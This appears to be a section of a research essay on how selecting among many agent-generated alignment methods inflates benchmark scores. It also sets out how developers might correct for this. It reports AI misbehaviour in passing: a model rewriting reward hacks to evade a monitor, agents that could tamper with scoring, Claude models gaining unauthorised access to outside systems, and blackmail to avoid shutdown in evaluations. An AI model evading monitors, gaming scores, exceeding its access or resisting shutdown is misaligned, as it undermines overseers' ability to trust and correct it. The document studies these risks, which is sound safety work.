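Two other runs, in which a judge filtered out unsurprising proposals, show that the leaderboard and the audit can rank two winners differently. For sycophancy, the filtered run's winner scored higher on the leaderboard than the ordinary run's winner but did worse under Petri, where it was only slightly safer than the untrained model. For power seeking, the two winners had similar leaderboard scores, but the filtered run's winner was much safer under Petri.

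### What a single benchmark does to the winner

The clearest failures of validity come from searches that scored methods on a single benchmark. In the jailbreak experiment by Chen and colleagues, three teams scored 453 methods, each team using one benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3 percent of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2 percent on JailbreakBench and 79.2 percent on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks it had never seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, each winner's average score was within 0.03 of the untrained model's. Each winner improved on one unseen benchmark and got worse on the other two.

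Noise can't explain a loss this large, because the best of 150 equally good candidates would score only about 9 points too high on a 200-question benchmark. The high scores also didn't require a very long search. Each agent scored only about 19 methods, though agents could build on one another's work.

The main jailbreak run tried 152 methods, almost exactly as many as each single-benchmark team scored, but its score combined three benchmarks. Its top method beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark and carried over better than the single-benchmark winners. This suggests that, at around 150 candidates, the choice of metric matters more than the number of candidates. Adding candidates could still do harm, because a longer search might find more tricks that work on only one benchmark. Testing random candidates from each team on the unseen benchmarks would show whether the winners transfer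 worse than methods that nobody selected.

The prompt-injection experiment had a more mixed result. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the headroom on Open-Prompt-Injection, the one benchmark its team optimised for. On two related tests from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack and defend prompts, it gained almost nothing on hijacking and got worse on extraction. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method learned one benchmark's surface features. But a chart in an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, shows the method also closing 69.4 percent of the headroom on InjecAgent, which was also held out.

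InjecAgent looks quite different from the optimised benchmark because the model has to use tools, but both test whether the model follows an instruction hidden in material it processes. The Tensor Trust extraction test instead measures whether an attacker can get the model to reveal a secret. The method probably learned only to ignore planted instructions. A team that had reserved only InjecAgent would have concluded that the score was accurate, while one with only Tensor Trust would have concluded that it was worthless. A team should therefore reserve more than one kind of test.

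An evaluation can also lose validity without a search over hundreds of methods. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on invented dilemmas that resembled an evaluation in which a model can, for example, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The best version of this data cut the measured rate of misbehaviour from 22 percent to about 3 percent. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out automated audits, so the evaluation became less able to detect the problem. A dataset about a tenth of the size, in which users face the dilemma and the model advises them, gave the same improvement on the evaluation and better results on a broader automated assessment, so the evaluation score alone could not have shown which dataset was better.

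### Transfer in the April study

Wen and colleagues say that unlimited submissions made the April project's test set essentially a validation set. Tasks on which no agent had optimised the winning ideas are therefore better tests of them. The table gives the performance gap recovered, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for maths and coding come from Anthropic's summary of the project.

| Idea | Maths | Coding |
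| --- | --- | --- |
| Best on chat (0.97) | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best on chat | 0.75 | Below zero |

The best idea lost almost none of its score on maths but half of it on coding, where it still did twice as well as the human baseline. Wen and colleagues say the second idea failed because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code than for maths. So the drop on coding doesn't prove that the chat scores were wrong, because an idea can work as well on chat as its score suggests and still depend on something that coding lacks. The drop counts as an error in the chat score only if people read that score as a measure of how well the idea works in general.

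The transfer scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers allowed changes to each method's settings on the new tasks. If they chose the settings using the same scores they reported, they were again selecting the best of several results.

The production test on Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise, probably didn't use the best method. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it in the technical report as one that had scored 0.78 on chat, well below the best score of 0.97. The method needs the base model to show clear preferences between two replies, and on production data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had tried only one simple way of asking for them. The result is a reason to doubt that gains will transfer to production, but it is weak evidence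 about how the 0.97 method would have done.

### Using up a held-out test

A held-out test stops being held out once it influences a choice. Chen and colleagues used held-out scores to pick from the top three methods on each leaderboard. They point out that this made the held-out benchmark a validation set for that choice and left Petri as the test. This doesn't affect their finding that the top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks, because those methods were selected regardless of their held-out scores.

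One such choice inflates the held-out score only modestly. If three methods are equally good and the held-out benchmark has 200 right-or-wrong questions, the best of the three scores is about 3 points too high, compared with 9 points for the best of 150. With 95 percent confidence, the guarantee for adaptive search limits the error to 9.6 points for an unused test, 10.9 after one choice among three methods, and 14.7 after one choice among 150.

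Bias in the held-out score builds up because many decisions amount to selecting on it. If a winner fails the held-out test and the team sends the agents back to work, the test has become part of the search. The same happens if a team extends a run because the held-out score looks promising, or publishes only the methods that pass. If a team tried ten equally good winners in turn and kept the one with the best held-out score, that score would overstate the method's true performance by about 5 points.

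Teams can slow this down by dividing the reserve into sealed parts and recording every use, but the parts can't be too small. A score on 200 questions is accurate only to within about 7 points, so a team with 600 spare questions can make at most three parts of that size. It also makes sense to use the least valuable tests first and save the most independent one for the final candidate.

A benchmark also stops being held out once a paper names it. The agents in the August study never saw the names of the held-out benchmarks, but the paper now lists them, and agents in later runs search the web for earlier work before they propose a method. Later searches on the same ten faults will therefore need new held-out benchmarks.

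## Deciding when the divergence matters

New held-out benchmarks take time to build, so a team needs to know which of its decisions depend on them. A leaderboard result can inform which method to pursue, whether to adopt it, what to claim about it in a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks), and whether to hand more of the research to agents. An inflated score can be harmless when the team is choosing a method to pursue but dangerous when it is deciding whether to give agents more of the research.

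### Four decisions

Choosing which method to pursue depends only on the ranking. In the Gaussian model with independent errors, shrinking the scores leaves the ranking unchanged, so selection optimism inflates the estimate of how good the winner is but doesn't change which candidate to pick.

Under other assumptions it misleads them about both. If errors are so negatively correlated with true values that expected true value falls as the score rises, the lowest scorer is the best choice. Rare exploits can also make a higher score predict a lower true value. Suppose s_V = 10, s_E = 5, and one candidate in a thousand gets 60 undeserved points. A candidate that scores 38 points above average then has an expected true value of 28. One that scores 50 above average has an expected true value of −5, because there is a 94 percent chance that it is an exploit.

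Deciding whether to adopt a method means comparing it with something that wasn't on the leaderboard, usually the method already in use. Optimism in the winner's score can mislead this comparison even in the Gaussian model. In the earlier shrinkage example, the winner scored 39.6, which fell to 33.7 after correction. If the current method closes 36 percent of the headroom on a large fresh test, the winner looks better than the current method before the correction but worse after it.

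Side effects matter for adoption too. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that measurably reduced general ability, but all ten reported methods scored lower than the untrained model on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On five faults the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The check used 200 prompts, so it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers also didn't test whether the safety gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which production models normally go through.

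In a safety case, the actual value of the score matters. When Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for the early Claude Opus 4.8, the best of just over 50 solutions scored 65 percent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. If the solutions were all equally good and their score errors had a standard deviation of 3 points, the 65 would be nearly 7 points too high, and the real gap would be about 14 points instead of 7.

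Handing research to agents is the hardest of the four to undo. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the research is safe or good. A developer could decide that agents are ready partly because of an inflated score, and the hand-off would remove the people who might have found the mistake. The low rate of cheating in the August study is weak evidence of readiness. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent could cherry-pick runs or tamper with the scoring.

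### How many candidates use up a safety margin

Suppose a developer always claims 10 points less than the winner's score. The claim is right on average until selection optimism reaches 10 points. Let n* be the number of candidates at which this happens. For a margin of M points, setting the Gaussian forecast equal to M gives

m_n* = M · √(s_V² + s_E²) / s_E²,

where m_n* is the expected maximum of n* standard normal draws. The table uses M = 10 and s_V = 10.

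| s_E | Required m_n* | n* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6.73 | 70 billion |
| 5 | 4.47 | 150,000 |
| 6 | 3.24 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 2.49 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 8 |

Increasing the typical error from 5 points to 7 reduces the permitted number of candidates from 150,000 to 100. The usual approximation for the expected maximum, √(2 ln n), shows why:

n* ≈ exp( M²(s_V² + s_E²) / (2s_E⁴) ).

This formula gives values several times too low for the cases in the table, but it correctly shows how n* depends on s_E. The error appears to the fourth power inside an exponential because optimism grows so slowly with n that only a large change in n can offset a small change in s_E. Near s_E = 5, a 1 percent increase in s_E lowers n* by almost a third.

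A team is unlikely to know s_E that precisely. If it scores 20 candidates twice and estimates an error variance of 36, the true variance could easily be 24 or 48, and n* could be anything from 110 to 340,000. Estimating n* to within a factor of two would take about 400 candidates scored twice.

A fixed limit on the number of experiments is therefore a poor way to protect a claim. A limit of 10,000 leaves 1.4 points of the margin unused if s_E is 5, but overshoots it by 5.5 points if s_E is 7. It makes more sense to let the search run and calculate the deduction afterwards. With the same uncertain variance, the forecast optimism for 10,000 candidates is between 8 and 15 points, which is a manageable range. (A limit can still be useful against exploits.)

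Even n* is generous, because a claim that is right on average is wrong about half the time. For a given score, the winner's true value varies around the corrected score with a standard deviation of s_V · s_E / √(s_V² + s_E²), which is 4.5 points when s_E = 5. To be 95 percent confident, a developer has to deduct another 7.4 points, for a total of 13.3 points with 150 candidates and 16 points with 10,000. A 10-point margin gives 95 percent confidence only if the winner came from about five candidates or fewer.

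All of this applies to claims that get stronger as the winning score rises. If the claim is that the winner meets a fixed standard, such as closing at least 30 percent of the headroom, then in the Gaussian model testing more candidates makes the claim more likely to be true, because the winner's true value keeps rising.

### Three forecasts at three sizes

The next table gives the selection optimism in points of headroom closed, with the winner's expected true value in brackets. True values are relative to the average candidate, except in the second row, where they are relative to the starting candidate.

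| Case | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent Gaussian errors | 6 (22) | 9 (34) | 11 (43) |
| Error inherited over ten generations | 7 (21) | 15 (43) | 20 (58) |
| One exploit per 10,000 candidates | 6 (22) | 40 (16) | 66 (22) |

The first row assumes s_V = 10 and s_E = 5. In the second row, each generation consists of n/10 variations on the last winner. The standard deviation is 2 points for each variation's change in true value, 1 for its change in systematic error, and 2 for the noise added by each scoring. The third row is the same as the first, except that exploits get 60 undeserved points. All three rows ignore the ceiling at 100 percent, which would limit the highest scores in the last column.

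Most of these inputs are guesses.

| Input | Cells affected | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 candidates | First column | Measured: Chen and colleagues averaged 160 per fault |
| 10,000 candidates | Second column | Measured, but only outside alignment, in Li's search |
| 1,000,000 candidates | Third column | Guess, from projected spending |
| s_E = 5 | First and third rows | Part calculation, part guess: limited test questions alone give about 3 |
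| s_V = 10 | First and third rows | Guess |
| Ten generations | Second row | Guess: a 48-hour run has time for about 32 |
| Size of each inherited change | Second row | Guess |
| One exploit per 10,000 | Third row | Guess |
| Bonus of 60 points | Third row | Guess, near a measured gap: over-refusing jailbreak methods closed about 52 points more than methods that passed |

With 100 candidates, the three cases are practically indistinguishable, so a pilot run of that size can't show which row a pipeline belongs to, even if the team measures the optimism perfectly. With 10,000, the largest forecast is more than four times the smallest. The third row's forecast of 40 points averages two possible outcomes. There is a 60 percent chance that the winner is an exploit, with an optimism of about 61 points, and a 40 percent chance that it is genuine, with an optimism of about 9.

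The exploit rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Apart from lucky re-runs, none of the cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed among 1,601 methods reached the top three on a leaderboard. This puts the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of successful cheating at about 1 in 530, not counting exploits that the monitors missed. At 1 in 530, the jump in optimism would come within a few hundred candidates.

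The second row depends on the number of generations. If a team divided 10,000 candidates into 100 generations of 100, the formula would give 84 points of inherited error, far more than a real search is likely to accumulate.

### When to stop searching

A search should stop when the expected true gain from another candidate is worth less than the candidate costs. In the Gaussian model, this gain is about

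s_V² / ( n · m_n · √(s_V² + s_E²) )

points, to within about a tenth. With s_V = 10, s_E = 5 and candidates at $10 each, the next point of true value costs about $500 after 150 candidates, $46,000 after 10,000 and $5.6 million after a million. For a widely used model, a point of real safety could easily be worth $46,000, so cost alone will rarely stop a cheap search early.

Exploits are a stronger reason to stop. If one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit with a 60-point bonus and nobody inspects the winner, the winner's expected true value peaks at about 900 candidates and then falls, even if candidates are free. If one in 1,000 is an exploit, the peak is at about 130. Reading the code and outputs of the top-scoring candidates is usually better than stopping at the peak, but a team that can't do this has a good reason to keep its searches short.

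The stopping rule is easy to calculate. The main objection is that someone has to decide how much a point of safety is worth, and a point on the leaderboard may not be worth the same everywhere on the scale. The formula also assumes that new candidates resemble the old ones. In two of Chen and colleagues' runs, the agents switched to a better type of training around the midpoint, and a rule based on the earlier candidates might have ended those runs too soon.

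### What to spend on fresh tests

Because extra candidates add so little, a team can spend part of its search budget on fresh tests with very little loss. Suppose the team has $10,000, enough for 1,000 candidates. Setting aside a tenth for fresh tests lowers the winner's expected true value by 0.3 points. Setting aside a fifth lowers it by 0.6 points, and setting aside half lowers it by 1.8.

A fifth seems a reasonable default when the result will support a claim. In this example that is $2,000, which pays for people to check 150 of the winner's answers (about $1,100) and for several thousand Petri conversations. Smaller searches need a larger share, because the human check costs the same whatever the size of the search. The check adds nearly three-quarters to the cost of a $1,500 run of 150 candidates.

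Fresh tests also take people's time. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting it. A test improves safety only if the team is prepared to act on a bad result. If a team will pursue the top method anyway, it can postpone the fresh test until it has to decide whether to adopt the method.

### When to retire a judge

A team should stop using a judge to guide the search once it overrates winners noticeably more than ordinary candidates. To check this, the team has people grade 150 answers from the latest winner and 150 from randomly chosen candidates, then compares the judge's error on the two sets. If people disagree with the judge on 10 percent of answers, the measured difference is accurate to within about 7 points, and the measurement costs $2,250. A team with a 10-point margin could reasonably stop using the judge when the measured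 difference exceeds 7 points.

This catches only large problems. Reducing the uncertainty to 3 points takes about 850 answers from each set and costs nearly $13,000. A schedule based on the number of candidates would be cheaper, but it has the same weakness as any fixed limit on experiments, because the safe number depends strongly on an error nobody knows well.

After a team replaces a judge, the old and new scores can't be compared until both judges have graded some of the same candidates. Replacement also uses up a reserve judge, which shouldn't be the one the team is keeping for the final check.

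### What to report with a claim

Any claim based on a selected method should come with the number of candidates, the average score, the corrected score and the result of a fresh test. A reader could then redo the calculation assuming a larger error.

Each benchmark that Chen and colleagues used runs within about half an hour. If a full evaluation takes that long on one GPU, scoring 20 candidates again costs only about $30 in GPU time.

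A more serious objection is that a corrected score looks precise but is still too high if the team has mistaken systematic error for true value. Reporting n can also penalise honest teams, because a team that logs every seed and local trial will report a larger n than one that counts only official submissions. A common definition of a candidate would help, as would publishing the logs.

### What developers reported in 2026

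The developers' risk documents discuss Goodhart's law mainly as contamination, where evaluations have influenced training. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, argues that contamination and Goodhart's law pose little significant risk. The company's broader *Risk Report*, from the same month, argues something similar about contamination.

In its April risk update for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns more directly about selection, saying that frequent iteration against evaluations can cause overfitting even if nobody trains on them, especially when the interventions have many adjustable parts. To prevent this, the company uses audits and monitoring as a test set, which nobody trains or iterates against while developing a fix. When the audits or monitoring reveal a problem, researchers build a simple evaluation that recreates it and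 use that as a validation set. The training data for the fix comes from a third source.

This is a sensible design, similar to the use of held-out tests in the August study. But Anthropic acknowledges that it sometimes acts on what the audits find, so the test set still influences training indirectly. The company thinks the risk of Goodharting from contamination or overfitting is low. In its discussion, it doesn't say how many fixes the researchers tried or give a numerical correction.

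In one experiment from the same document, Anthropic took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. With one attempt, none of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to ten rounds of five variants, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 percent did. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train against this monitor, and ordinary AARs don't see a judge's reasoning either. Still, 50 attempts is a third of a typical run, so a small n gives little protection against a search that targets the judge's mistakes.

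METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 poses very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development, and found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude's published review of the August report found that some evaluations had leaked into training data.

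OpenAI is still working out what its safety cases should contain. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. A count of the alternatives from which each result was selected would be easy to add.

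The best disclosure of this kind is in a research paper by Chen and colleagues, who give the approximate number of methods behind their best score and the direction of the bias but don't estimate its size.

### Missed gains and irreversible mistakes

Being strict about selected results can mean discarding a good method because its score might be inflated. Carlsmith's argument about automating alignment research gives a reason to take that loss seriously. If AI greatly speeds up capability research while safety research waits for slow and scarce human experts, the safety work may not finish in time. Carlsmith doubts that developers will manage long pauses, and concludes that whether alignment research can be automated safely is central to the outcome. He is most optimistic about research that experiments can check, which includes the work AARs do.

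Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a single bad assessment. They point out that most sciences recover from errors because later experiments expose them, but an overoptimistic alignment assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. They describe a plan in which each generation of agents helps assess the next, so one undetected mistake could also undermine later assessments.

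The incidents of 2026 give some support to both views. Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. An agent-run search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth dated from January and was in a set of transcripts that the search missed. It came to light only in August, while staff were gathering records for METR. Anthropic was able to find and investigate these errors after the fact, as Carlsmith's approach requires, but this took months, and a more capable model might have hidden its actions. The incidents show that assessments can fail, but nobody has traced these failures to selection among candidates, so they don't show how often selection is the cause.

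For most decisions about selected methods, the two views don't conflict. A team can search widely, pursue the top scorer and still deduct the optimism from the results it claims. The deduction causes no delay, and a human check of 150 answers takes about one working day. The views do conflict over faults that appear only in long tasks. If three-day trials at $2,000 each varied as much as Petri ratings do, detecting a one-point difference between two methods would take 161 trials of each and cost $644,000. A developer might reasonably adopt the more promising method without that evidence, provided it can withdraw the method later.

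OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a staged rollout that makes such a withdrawal easier. Models start in sandboxed research environments, go through alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and only then reach outside users. A method with an uncertain score can move through the early stages while more evidence comes in.

A hand-off to agents needs a stricter standard. If a mistaken hand-off would do 1,000 times as much harm as a successful one does good, the chance that the safety claim is false has to be below about 0.1 percent. In the Gaussian model with s_E = 5, this requires deducting 13.8 points from the corrected score, compared with 7.4 for 95 percent confidence. The larger deduction looks manageable.

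But the Gaussian model leaves out exploits. If one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, the winner among 150 candidates will be an exploit about 1.5 percent of the time, and its score will then be about 60 points too high, which is more than any reasonable deduction would cover. Reducing the risk to 0.1 percent would take an independent check that catches at least 14 out of 15 exploits, and a second judge with similar blind spots is unlikely to catch that many.

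A developer without such a check can still let agents do much of the work, as long as people can find and reverse mistakes. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which agents continue their research without waiting for approval, while people evaluate the results as they come in and intervene when they find a problem.
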